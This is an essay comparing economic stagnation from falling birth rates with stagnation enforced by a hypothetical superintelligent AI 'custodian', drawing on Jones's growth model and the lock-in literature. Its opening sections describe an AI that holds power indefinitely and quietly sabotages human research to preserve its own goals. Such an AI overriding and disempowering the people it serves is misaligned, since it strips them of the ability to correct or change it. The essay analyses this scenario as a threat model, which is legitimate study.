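# Recovering from stagnation: falling birth rates compared with stagnation enforced by a superintelligent AI

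## Two kinds of stagnation and what it means to be able to leave one

Stagnation is a lasting condition in which knowledge, technology and living standards stop improving, or nearly stop. Steady growth in living standards began only about two hundred years ago, with the Industrial Revolution, and nothing guarantees that it will continue. It could end without any war, plague or collapse. In undirected stagnation, people have so few children, and new ideas become so hard to find, that progress gradually stops although nobody wants it to. In enforced stagnation, an agent with overwhelming power stops progress and prevents it from restarting. That agent is usually imagined as a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Daily life could feel much the same in both conditions, but people's chances of getting out might be very different.

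### Ideas, births and custodians

A farmer gains less from a second tractor than from the first, and a tenth would go unused. Adding more of the same equipment therefore raises income only for a while. But every farmer in the world can use a better tractor design at the same time. For this reason, economists trace lasting growth in income per person to new ideas, including designs, medicines, methods and scientific results. Ideas come from people. Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, reports an illustration by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones in which each person has one idea a year. A constant population then keeps adding to the stock of knowledge, whereas a shrinking population adds less each year, and the stock levels off. The problem is worse if ideas get harder to find, because each improvement then takes more researchers than the last.

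Whether the world's population shrinks depends mainly on fertility, the number of children the average woman has. Replacement fertility is about 2.1, which is two children to replace their parents and a little more because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. In 2022, according to Gilson, the world average was 2.3, down from 5 in the 1950s, and two-thirds of humanity lived in countries below replacement. The American rate in 2020 was 1.6. At that rate, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before. The decline compounds, so after ten generations, or roughly three centuries, there are fewer than seven births for every hundred at the start. In one possible outcome of Jones's model, which he calls the Empty Planet, living standards level off while the population shrinks toward zero.

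A custodian is a superintelligent AI that keeps humans alive and decides what they may change. No such system exists. The idea rests on Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could probably keep power for millions of years if its military and economic power were uncontested, at least for a time. They assume only AI of roughly human ability, so their argument doesn't require a superintelligence. An AI's goals might drift as it keeps learning, and a very cautious institution could avoid this danger by halting philosophy or, at the extreme, all technological and social progress. They are especially confident that an institution could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because such stability is compatible with a complete standstill. A custodian might therefore stop change to protect its own purposes,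 even if it disliked neither humans nor progress. The paper mostly doesn't address how likely anyone is to build such a system.

### A matched pair of worlds

Imagine two worlds in the year 2500. Each has two billion people, with the same incomes, the same health and a life expectancy of ninety. Each has the same number of births, well below replacement. Nobody's standard of living has risen for a century in either. (The numbers are arbitrary. Only the match matters.)

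In the undirected world, growth has stopped because there are few young people to become researchers and the remaining problems are very hard. Research is still allowed, and a government could double its science budget or pay parents large sums to have a third child. Some governments have tried both, with little effect.

In the other world, a custodian has stopped growth. It runs good hospitals and keeps the power on. It could solve many of the problems that researchers in the undirected world are stuck on, but it doesn't. When people begin work that might lead somewhere new, the custodian makes sure it fails.

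The undirected world keeps shrinking, so the custodian's world has to shrink at the same pace, or the two will soon differ in more than the cause of their stagnation. The two worlds are matched on how people live, but not on which machines exist. We must also assume that AI has not taken over the search for ideas in the undirected world, or the shortage of researchers would hardly matter. Jones named advances in AI as one of the unknowns in 2022, and this assumption looks much more demanding now than it did then.

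Neither world is a forecast. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) judged that civilization is unlikely to stay broadly as it is into the distant future. They thought total stasis was unlikely even among futures where civilization does stay broadly the same. Their doubt applies more strongly to the undirected world, where nobody would restore the standstill after a disturbance.

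### Lock-in, recoverability and revisability

A condition that is going to last is usually called lock-in, but writers on the long-term future disagree about what the term means, and their disagreement matters for comparing the two kinds of stagnation. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, describes the loss of our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. In Ord's sense, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change".

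Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote that definition but define lock-in through uncertainty instead, which avoids having to say for whom something is almost impossible. Answering that would require deciding which entities count and what options each of them has, and this quickly gets difficult. For example, if somebody creates beings that dislike a certain reform, and these beings have every physical means of carrying it out but never will, it is unclear whether the reform is possible for them. Under the uncertainty definition, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and there is much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary, very well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilizations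 like ours.

William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), agrees with them for a related reason. Defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape excludes rulers who could change things at any time but don't, and he regards those as central cases. He also concedes that, under the broader definition, no sharp line divides lock-in from ordinary cases in which early events shape later ones.

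In the custodian's world, the custodian can restart progress at any time. If its options count, the standstill is not almost impossible to change, so there is no lock-in on Ord's wording. If only the humans' options count, there is. The definition by uncertainty avoids this problem, but it ignores who can act. If the prospects of the undirected world were equally settled, that world would be exactly as locked in as the custodian's. This is a merit for forecasting but a serious loss when comparing these two worlds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge a related weakness in their definition, which groups a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess with the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

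It seems best to keep their definition of lock-in and use a second word, revisability, for the idea Ord was trying to express. Revisability is the degree to which the people living under an arrangement, or their descendants, can still change it. This definition counts the humans' options but not the custodian's. A very stable arrangement can also be very revisable, such as a constitution that only a vote of the citizens can change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think stability of roughly that sort might be good.

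Recoverability is the chance that a stagnation, once under way, ends in renewed and lasting progress before civilization ends. Some writers prefer an all-or-nothing notion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves its strictest category for harm from which no later action would let society recover, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts a change as irreversible only if, among other things, revoking it is impossible or extremely costly. This kind of notion fails in a case from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and humanity has a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the usual reasons to avoid it, but calling it one becomes very odd if humanity does later escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord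 answer that potential comes in degrees. If the regime takes over and the slight chance of escape later disappears, two catastrophes have happened, one at each loss.

The chance of recovery that matters here is the real one, whatever people believe about it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. Everyone else hopes, reasonably given their evidence, that the resistance will win, but their society has no chance of recovery. The opposite mistake is possible in the undirected world, where a discouraged population might write off a recovery that was fairly likely. A chance can be real in this sense even if the laws of nature fix every outcome in advance. Greaves points out that a fair coin would still, in a useful sense, have an even chance of landing heads. A society can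 have a chance of recovery in the same sense.

Recoverability and revisability usually occur together, but a stagnation can have one without the other. If a custodian has a timer that will release the people under its control after five hundred years, the stagnation is fully recoverable, but those people have no say in it. A contented population that could restart research in any year, but almost certainly never will, has a say but little prospect of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of permanent disaster. In a collapse, civilization loses the capacity it needs, while in disempowerment humans lose both meaningful influence and the means of restoring it. People in the undirected world have too little capacity, though they are far from collapse, while people in the custodian's world have too little influence.

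### Why a society stays where it is

A society may stay put because leaving is hard, because leaving no longer seems worth the cost, or because someone prevents it.

An island settlement of three hundred people that has lost its last boatbuilder is an example of plain difficulty. Everyone wants to reach the mainland, but they cannot make a boat that would survive the crossing. Difficulty can also be social. In a toy example by the blogger Scott Alexander, retold on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), every citizen must take painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who refuses. They all hate the system, but it survives because no one can safely be the first to stop.

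*What Is Lock-In?*, a survey of the concept for the group Formation Research, mentions a milder case, the QWERTY keyboard layout, which remains standard although it is not the best arrangement for typing English. A typist could switch this afternoon, but would work slowly for weeks and still find the old layout on every other keyboard in the office, all for a modest gain. So people stay with QWERTY, and it is hard to say they are wrong to.

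Japan is a historical example of prevention. During a period of relative isolation, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recount that the government turned back to firearms after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared the well-armed foreigners. The suppression ended because Japan had outsiders to fear, and a custodian that rules the whole earth would have none, except possibly aliens.

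The three cases differ in what it would take for each society to change. The islanders would leave if they had a boatbuilder. The office would probably switch to a keyboard that doubled typing speed. Japan could not change until its government changed its mind. Undirected stagnation resembles the first two cases, because good ideas are hard to find and millions of couples conclude, each for their own reasons, that another child is not worth what they would give up. Enforced stagnation resembles Japan's, because the AI prevents change.

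*What Is Lock-In?* quotes Ord's division of unrecoverable dystopias, which is roughly similar. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want their world but cannot coordinate to change it. In a desired dystopia, they want it but are misguided. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes it on the rest. The similarity is limited in one respect, because the people in Ord's desired dystopia are mistaken, while a society that decides a way out is not worth the sacrifice may be right.

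A society that is prevented from leaving stagnation can also seem content to stay. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictatorship equipped with advanced AI would probably endorse their ruler, because somebody would have designed them to. They would not try to leave, so they would not discover that they could not. To find out whether a society is free to leave, one therefore has to ask what would happen if its people wanted to.

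### The recovery rate, and what it leaves out

The two worlds are easier to compare using the recovery rate, which is the chance per century that an ongoing stagnation ends in renewed progress. If the rate is a constant *r*, the chance that the stagnation outlasts *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and its average length is 1/*r* centuries. At a rate of 5 percent, about 60 percent of stagnations would last a thousand years, and half would end within about 1,350 years. At 0.01 percent, it would take nearly 700,000 years for half to end.

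If the recovery rate stays constant and above zero, however small, recovery is certain eventually, provided that civilization lasts long enough. But the rate could fall, or civilization could end first. Suppose the rate starts at 10 percent per century and halves every century, as it might if the population were dwindling. The chance of ever recovering is then only about 19 percent, and most of that chance comes in the first two centuries. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord uses the fossil record to put total natural existential risk at no more than about one in 10,000 per century. If the risk of extinction were that high and there were no other threats, a stagnant civilization with a recovery rate of one in 10,000 per century would have even odds of recovering before it went extinct.

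The recovery rate doesn't show who controls whether a world recovers. Suppose the rate is 1 percent in both worlds. In the undirected world, that figure combines the chances of a rebound in births, a better way of organizing research, and a lucky discovery. In the custodian's world, it is the chance that the custodian relents. The two rates can be equal, since the undirected world's rate already accounts for how likely people are to try to recover and how likely they are to succeed. But people in the undirected world can try to raise their rate, perhaps to 2 percent, while people in the custodian's world can only wait or plead with the custodian.

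### Where the classifications leave the question

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, applies it to threats of premature extinction or of "the permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development, as quoted by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. His 2013 paper in *Global Policy* treats permanent stagnation as a separate class, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it would have nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. One variety is plateauing, in which progress levels off permanently without a collapse. The undirected world fits this description if it never recovers. In another class, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but in a dismally and irremediably flawed form. The custodian's world could belong to either class, depending on whether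 a custodian's technology counts as humanity's own.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible condition with almost no value. A comfortable plateau is hard to classify in this scheme, because nothing has collapsed and two billion healthy people living to ninety do not sound terrible. Whether their world counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could call even a permanently prosperous world dystopian because it falls so far short of what was attainable. It is similarly unclear whether a custodian's world in which everyone lives well would count as a dystopia.

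Under both schemes, which are based on permanence and lost potential, enforced stagnation is no worse than the undirected kind when the two are equally permanent. Yet people who write about them describe them very differently. Gilson reports that Jones does not see collapse as much of a problem, since living standards in his model stop rising but never fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable regime that a supervolcano destroys after thousands of years, and they place the worst of the damage at the moment the regime took over. Some of this contrast comes from the choice of examples. Tyrannies in fiction and history tend to be miserable, and Greaves has in mind a takeover that leaves most future people in very poor conditions, while the plateau in Jones's model is comfortable. The usual examples therefore differ in how well people live as well as in whether they can leave the stagnation.

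The matched pair removes that difference by giving both worlds the same welfare level, meaning how well people's lives go at a given time. If the custodian's world still seems much worse, present welfare cannot be the reason, and revisability is the natural explanation to suspect. But a skeptic can reasonably reply that a world with less chance of recovering also has a worse outlook for everyone born later, so future welfare might explain the judgment. The question is whether enforced stagnation is worse because of people's welfare, present or future, or because they have lost the power to change course.

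## How a shrinking population slows growth, and whether delay closes the way back

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that a society can wait so long to raise its birth rate that even the best policy then leads to the Empty Planet, an outcome in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. If delay does make recovery impossible, falling birth rates could trap a civilization as firmly as a superintelligent AI that enforces stagnation. Much of the contrast between the two cases would then disappear, because stagnation from falling birth rates seems escapable on the grounds that nobody prevents people from ending it.

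### Why knowledge approaches a ceiling

In the model, total output is *Y = AN*, where *N* is the number of people and *A* is the stock of knowledge, so income per person is *A*. Knowledge grows each year at the rate *αN^λ / A^β*, where α is a constant. The population falls at a steady rate η, say 1 percent a year. People have their ideas while they work, so nobody is a full-time researcher.

The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and a little less if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they don't get harder, so a population of fixed size raises knowledge by the same percentage every year. At β = 3, each time knowledge doubles, its growth rate for the same population falls to an eighth.

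Growth runs out in a steadily shrinking population because the total human effort still to come is finite. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, next year supplies 99 percent as many person-years as this year, the year after that about 98 percent, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the sum is only one hundred times this year's figure, so everyone who lives from now on will together do as much thinking as today's population would do in a century. A finite amount of effort can add only a finite amount of knowledge. Income keeps rising, but by less each decade, and it approaches a limit.

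That level depends on β. Suppose productivity, which here means *A*, is growing at 1 percent a year today. If ideas never get harder to find, a century's worth of effort raises income by about 170 percent. But case studies by Bloom and colleagues, on which Jones relies, suggest that β is about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 0.75. With the first pair of values, *A*³ rises in step with effort. A century's worth takes *A*³ from 1 to 4, and so *A* from 1 to about 1.6. With the second pair, *A* reaches about 1.9. Income therefore rises by roughly 60 to 90 percent from today's level.

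Jones estimates that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling, or around 250 years if ideas don't get harder to find. His formula gives those figures when the population falls by half a percent a year, although his text implies 1 percent. At 1 percent, the formula gives about 50 to 75 years, or just under a century if ideas don't get harder to find.

A constant population, even a small one, never reaches such a ceiling, but its progress can become extremely slow. If β = 3 and knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year, it takes about 230 years to double and nearly 1,900 more to double again. By then it is growing by less than 0.02 percent a year, which is also close to stagnation. So a return to replacement fertility would stop the population from vanishing but would not restore steady growth, which in this model requires a growing population.

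### The evidence from seventy years of falling birth rates

All of this depends on the assumption that more people produce more ideas, and recent evidence seems to count against it. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth between 1970 and 2020. One fewer birth per hundred people was associated with about 27 percent higher GDP per working-age adult, and total GDP was no lower. They argue that a shortage of young workers leads firms to adopt labor-saving technology. They say their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth.

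The economics blogger Noah Smith is unconvinced, because the result for countries loses statistical significance once the comparison accounts for education, urbanization and region. He also worries that the countries with low birth rates differed in other ways that helped them grow.

A more basic problem with using this evidence against Jones is that it compares countries that draw on the same pool of ideas. Ideas cross borders, so the population that matters in his model is that of all the countries that create them. A country with few births can use machines that engineers in other countries designed. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when the whole pool of inventors shrinks, and the world's population grew throughout the period. A further test by Acemoglu and colleagues even slightly supports Jones. Civilian deaths in the Second World War, which reduced populations without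 making them much older, were associated with lower income per person four decades later, while military deaths, which fell mostly on young men, were associated with higher income. The samples are small (31 countries at most), but the pattern suggests that a shortage of young workers, rather than a smaller population as such, brought the gains. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that the declines now coming are faster than any in their data.

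The historical record is therefore evidence of a force that counters the slowdown and might delay the ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth could survive a worldwide population decline lasting centuries.

### Two stable outcomes

In the second half of his paper, Jones lets people choose how many children to have instead of assuming that the population falls. They divide their time between work and child-rearing, and they care about their own consumption and the number of their descendants. They ignore the ideas their children will have, because almost all the benefit of those ideas goes to other people. As a result, they have fewer children than would be best for everyone.

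Jones compares families' choices with those of an imaginary planner, who wants what a typical family wants but also takes into account the ideas that more people would produce. A real government could try to approach the planner's choice by subsidizing births. In the calibration, families left to themselves spend an eighth of their time on children, and the population falls by half a percent a year. If the planner takes over early enough, people eventually spend 46 percent of their time on children. Births are then about twice deaths, the population grows by 1.16 percent a year, and income per person grows by 0.43 percent a year. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos.

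Surprisingly, the planner can also settle on the Empty Planet, because population growth and population decline can each sustain themselves. In a growing population, new ideas keep arriving at a steady rate, so an extra child is worth having partly for the ideas the child will contribute. When the population is shrinking, knowledge is already vast compared with the number of people, and one more person would add almost nothing to it in percentage terms. The planner then values children only as their families do, and so chooses the same shrinking population.

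Whether the planner leads society to the Expanding Cosmos or the Empty Planet depends on the ratio *x = A^β / N^λ*, which Jones loosely calls knowledge per person. Productivity grows at the rate 1/*x*, so growth slows as *x* rises. At *x* = 100 productivity grows by 1 percent a year, and at *x* = 400 by a quarter of a percent. While families follow their own preferences, knowledge rises and the population falls, so *x* keeps rising. A society that adopts the planner's policy at 100 or at 400 still reaches the Expanding Cosmos. The threshold is about 1,020, where productivity grows by slightly less than 0.1 percent a year. Above it, a planner with the same preferences leads society to the Empty Planet.

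The change is gradual. Just past the threshold, the planner still chooses a growing population, but it grows too slowly to bring *x* back down. When *x* reaches about 1,600, the planner lets the population start to shrink, and income rises by only 31 percent in total after that.

### How long a society could wait

Jones told Gilson that, on his calibration, the slowdown is "not right around the corner". He does not say how long a society has before it crosses the threshold. The dates that follow are calculated from his equation for *x* and are not results in his paper.

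With his numbers, *dx/dt* = 2 + 0.00375*x*. The 2 comes from the growth of knowledge and the other term from the loss of people. The solution is

*x(t)* = (*x₀* + 533) *e^(0.00375t)* − 533,

where *x₀* is the starting value. If productivity is growing by 1 percent a year when the decline begins, *x* starts at 100 and reaches 1,020 after about 240 years. By then the population is down to about 30 percent of its original size, and income has roughly doubled. A start at 2 percent growth adds only about twenty years.

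A population decline of half a percent a year is gentle. With thirty-year generations, it corresponds to about 1.8 children per woman, which is more than most rich countries now have. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, calculates that a fertility rate of 1.56 would shrink a population by about 0.9 percent a year, and a rate of 0.75 by about 3.35 percent. If the threshold stayed at 1,020, the first decline would cut the time allowed from 240 years to about 180, and the second would cut it to about 70. Both estimates are rough because the threshold depends on preferences, and people who wanted fewer children would have different preferences from those in the calibration.

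*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. The UN's central projection is for 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, and its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent. If the population fell by half a percent a year from 2056, the world would reach the threshold around 2300. The imaginary undirected world of 2500, with its two billion people, would be well past it.

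A decline would have to last a very long time to reach that point, and fertility might recover first. But Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, judge that persistently low fertility is likely, so a decline this long can't be dismissed as an artifact of the model.

### Impossible, or not worth the cost?

Under the equations, a society can still turn back after crossing the threshold. Knowledge per person falls, and productivity growth picks up, whenever the population grows faster than 2/(0.75*x*) a year. The longer a society has waited, the less population growth it needs to begin a recovery. The required rate is 0.26 percent a year at the threshold, 0.17 percent at *x* = 1,600 and only 0.04 percent at *x* = 6,400.

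Suppose a society waits until *x* is 1,600, which takes about 320 years from the same starting point and leaves a fifth of the original population. The planner would now let the population dwindle, but people instead have enough children for it to grow by 1.16 percent a year, the rate in the Expanding Cosmos. After a little over sixty years, or about two generations, the population has doubled and *x* is back below 1,020. The society has escaped the trap, because the planner would also recommend continued growth from then on.

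The planner rejects this course because parents would have to give up a large share of their working time now, while most of the benefits would come much later. The planner discounts the future by about 1.1 percent a year, so a benefit that arrives in 240 years counts for about 7 percent as much as the same benefit today.

Lowering that discount rate slightly removes the trap. Another calculation from the paper's equations shows that at 0.98 percent a year or less, with the rest of the calibration unchanged, the planner would eventually choose a growing population from any starting point, however late. Jones sets the rate equal to the yearly risk of death in a world where people live to ninety on average, which is a reasonable way to describe how individuals plan. But he notes that a planner may give more weight to future generations than individuals do, and a little more weight would be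 enough to keep a return to population growth worthwhile.

Other changes make the outlook worse. If extra income loses value faster than the main calibration assumes as people get richer, the Empty Planet can be the planner's only stable outcome, even for a society that acts at once. So the exact threshold of 1,020 deserves little confidence. The reason a threshold exists at all seems more robust: an additional person's ideas are worth less to the planner when few people are producing ideas and the stock of knowledge is already large.

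Kortum (2022), a discussion of *The End of Economic Growth?* published under the same title, points out that the paper's planner is strange. At a certain value of *x*, the planner is indifferent between a civilization that grows forever and one in which both population and technological change approach zero. Kortum says that if choosing the second seems wrong, economists should reformulate the planner's preferences. He also suggests that people may instead need to rethink their aversion to slow growth.

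Either way, the disagreement is about what is worth doing. The closure in Jones's model is more like an office keeping its QWERTY keyboards because switching doesn't seem worthwhile than like Japan's suppression of guns. A later generation that cared more about its descendants could restart growth. Under an AI custodian, the same change of heart would have no effect unless the custodian shared it. Delay in Jones's model therefore leaves later generations largely able to change course.

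Unwillingness may still lower the recovery rate a great deal, since a society that doesn't think recovery is worth the sacrifice probably won't recover. The people born into it may take little comfort in knowing that it could. The sacrifice is also large. A government would have to persuade people to spend nearly four times as much of their time on children as families in the model choose to. And if the decline never stops, recovery eventually becomes physically impossible, because a real population, unlike the one in the model, can't keep halving forever. At half a percent a year, nine billion people would become one million in about 1,800 years.

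### What the model leaves out

Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he lists several developments that could prevent the Empty Planet even if the forces in his model are real. AI could produce ideas quickly enough to keep living standards rising while the population falls, though in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold growth back. Medical discoveries could reduce mortality to zero, which would let the population grow despite low fertility. Evolution could eventually favor groups that have many children. Each would make recovery more likely than his equations imply, or make it unnecessary.

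Better education is a less promising remedy. Jones shows that it can make up for a falling population only in a knife-edge case, in which each generation gains more from the same sixteen years of schooling than the one before. He knows of no evidence that returns to education rise this way.

The model is too optimistic because it assumes that knowledge never decays. A society that decides to recover after five hundred years still has everything its ancestors knew. If people instead lost knowledge at a constant rate, living standards in the shrinking world would fall rather than level off. Jones recalls two cases that the economist Michael Kremer discussed. Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years, and the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses had limited importance for the world as a whole. But a world of a few million people would have fewer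 specialists to keep each skill alive, and written records may not be enough to preserve skills that people learn mainly by practice. If such a society lost the knowledge behind its hospitals and farms, it could no longer easily support the large families that a recovery requires. A recovery that was possible but not worth attempting could therefore become impossible.

### Hanson's pause and the slow restart

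The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He then asks how much innovation remains if the economy grows as usual until some date and shrinks forever afterward.

A shrinking economy produces a finite total over all future time, just as a shrinking population supplies a finite number of person-years. Hanson asks how long a growing economy of the same initial size would take to produce that total. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, the answer is

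*T = D log₂(1 + H/D)*.

In his main example, the world economy doubles every 23.9 years, as it has since 1980, until it starts to decline in thirty years. He assumes that it then shrinks as fast as the population would at 1.48 children per woman, halving every sixty years. The formula gives innovation during the decline equal to about 43 years of ordinary growth. Adding the thirty years before the decline brings the total to 73. The total falls to 58 if the economy halves every thirty years, and rises to 92 if it halves every 120 years. These figures measure how much innovation to expect, not when it would come, because innovation would arrive ever more slowly over the centuries of decline.

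Hanson's estimate needs fewer assumptions about preferences than the planner's threshold, but it depends heavily on the link between innovation and the size of the economy. He defends the link by saying that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. A reader replied that with much better institutions, innovation could be faster than today even if the population were only a tenth as large. If that reader is right, *T* could be far too low.

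In Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson makes the stronger claim that innovation "grinds to a halt" in a shrinking economy. Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that if the economy falls to half its peak, innovation should fall to half its peak rate rather than stop. They are right about any particular year. Hanson later explained that each new period's contribution dwindles to nothing compared with everything that came before. The two positions are compatible, and both hold in the Empty Planet equations, where knowledge never stops growing but never passes its ceiling. But the objection undermines another of Hanson's claims, that if people haven't found technical solutions to the decline before it starts, they probably never will. An economy at half its peak size would still be large, and people would have many decades to look for solutions.

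If the economy begins to grow again after a long decline, Hanson expects innovation to resume only once the economy is back to its size before the decline, and later still if the culture of innovation has weakened in the meantime. But he also treats innovation as proportional to the size of the economy, which implies that it would pick up gradually as the economy regrew and that only its return to full pace would be delayed.

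Jones's equation implies an even longer delay. If the society that waited 320 years then grows by 1.16 percent a year, its population regains its original size after about 140 years. At that point, productivity is growing by only about 0.16 percent a year, compared with 1 percent before the decline, when the population was the same size, because people have already found the easier ideas. A society could therefore make the right decision and see little result for several generations, which would make it hard to keep up the effort.

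Hanson nevertheless regards the standstill as temporary. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes the world's population starting to fall in about forty years, declining for several centuries, and then rising again. His forecast that the standstill will end depends on that later rise, unless machines take over finding ideas first.

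## Whether birth rates would recover on their own

Hanson doubts that governments will fix low fertility, but he forecasts that population will later rise through selection. If children from large families tend to have large families, groups with many children will make up more of each generation and may eventually be numerous enough to make the total population grow. In Jones's model, a late recovery requires a generation that cares more about its descendants, and selection could produce one without anyone being persuaded.

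Birth rates can recover through the growth of high-fertility groups, but only if some group has enough children and enough of those children stay in it. Even then, recovery takes centuries.

### Birth rates today

Women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each, down from about 4 children five decades ago, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines*. Africa still averages 4.1, and Chad 6.0. The UN's latest official projections, from 2024, give a slightly higher world figure of 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that a quarter of humanity lives in a country whose population has already peaked, and that the UN expects world population to fall only slightly after its peak, to 10.2 billion in 2100.

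The usual replacement level of 2.1 is also a little low for the world as a whole. In AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, Fernández-Villaverde puts it nearer 2.2, because selective abortion and higher mortality among young women raise the level in poorer countries.

The data don't yet show a rebound. Geruso and Spears, quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), found 24 countries where cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, had ever fallen below 1.9. No later cohort in any of those countries got back to 2.1. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted trends for 236 countries and territories. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the trends point downward and none is levelling off. In their conclusion,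 reproduced in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), their best guess is that fertility will rise slightly as women have the births they postponed. They think probably only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8, but add that AI or shifts in the make-up of the population could change all this.

Selection is a shift of that kind, and these data are a poor test of it because most countries have had low fertility for only a generation or two. The UN's projections stop in 2100, less than three generations away. Spears, Vyas and colleagues noted in *Long-term population projections* (2023) that projections beyond 2100 are rare and that none before theirs had quantified a rebound to replacement fertility.

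### How one percent could turn the total around

Suppose that 1 percent of people belong to a group that would double each generation if all its children stayed, which takes a little over four children per woman. If 80 percent of the children stay as adults, the group grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per generation. The other 20 percent join the majority and have families of the majority's size, with every hundred people having seventy-five children. For every hundred people at the start, the numbers are as follows.

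| Generation | High-fertility group | Everyone else | Total | Total if the group reproduces at 1.25 and keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 28.3 | 38.8 | 25.0 |
| 7 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 68.7 | 39.7 | 108.5 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 281.5 | 135.6 | 417.1 | 4.3 |

The population falls to a low of about 39 percent of its starting size after five generations and passes its starting size by the ninth. With thirty-year generations, the low point comes after 150 years and the full recovery after 270. The population would start growing again slightly before Jones's planner gives up on growth, which happens after about 180 years when the population shrinks this fast.

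The last column shows no recovery. The group still has more than enough children to replace itself, but 1.25 × 0.75 is about 0.94, so it shrinks by about 6 percent a generation. Its share of the population still rises, from 1 percent to about 11 percent by the twelfth generation, because everyone else is shrinking faster. A high-fertility group can therefore gain share for centuries without making the total population grow.

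Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, state the condition formally. Let *F_H* be the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group, *F_L* the number among everyone else (below 1), and *p* the share of the group's children who keep its habits. If nobody ever joins the group from outside, the population eventually shrinks whenever

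*p* × *F_H* < 1.

If outsiders' children sometimes adopt the larger family size, and a share *q* of them don't, the group can afford to lose a few more of its own, and the population shrinks when

*p* × *F_H* < [1 − *F_H F_L* + *F_L*(*F_H* − 1)*q*] / (1 − *F_L*).

In their worked example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and others have 0.33. The high-fertility group keeps 80 percent of its own children and attracts 25 percent of other people's children. The left side is then 0.96 and the right side about 0.975, so the population shrinks. Solving their equations shows that three-quarters of people would eventually be high-fertility, but the total population would still fall by about 1.3 percent a generation. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes would be strongly correlated in that society. Arenberg and colleagues think earlier writers were wrong to treat such correlations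 as evidence that growth must return.

Even a very small group is enough for the population to recover, provided that it keeps its habits for centuries. If the successful group in the table began as one person in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the population would fall to about 7 percent of its original size after eleven generations. It would pass its original size in the nineteenth generation, nearly six hundred years from the start.

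### The genetic version

The best-known numerical forecast of a rebound, in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019), is based on genetic inheritance. It starts from studies of twins and families, which suggest that the heritability of fertility, the share of variation in family size due to genetic differences, is roughly 20 to 40 percent within modern populations. Heritability seems to have been close to zero before birth rates fell, presumably because selection had already removed most of the relevant variation. Contraception and new ways of living then changed which traits lead to large families. For example, wanting children may matter much more once people can easily avoid having them.

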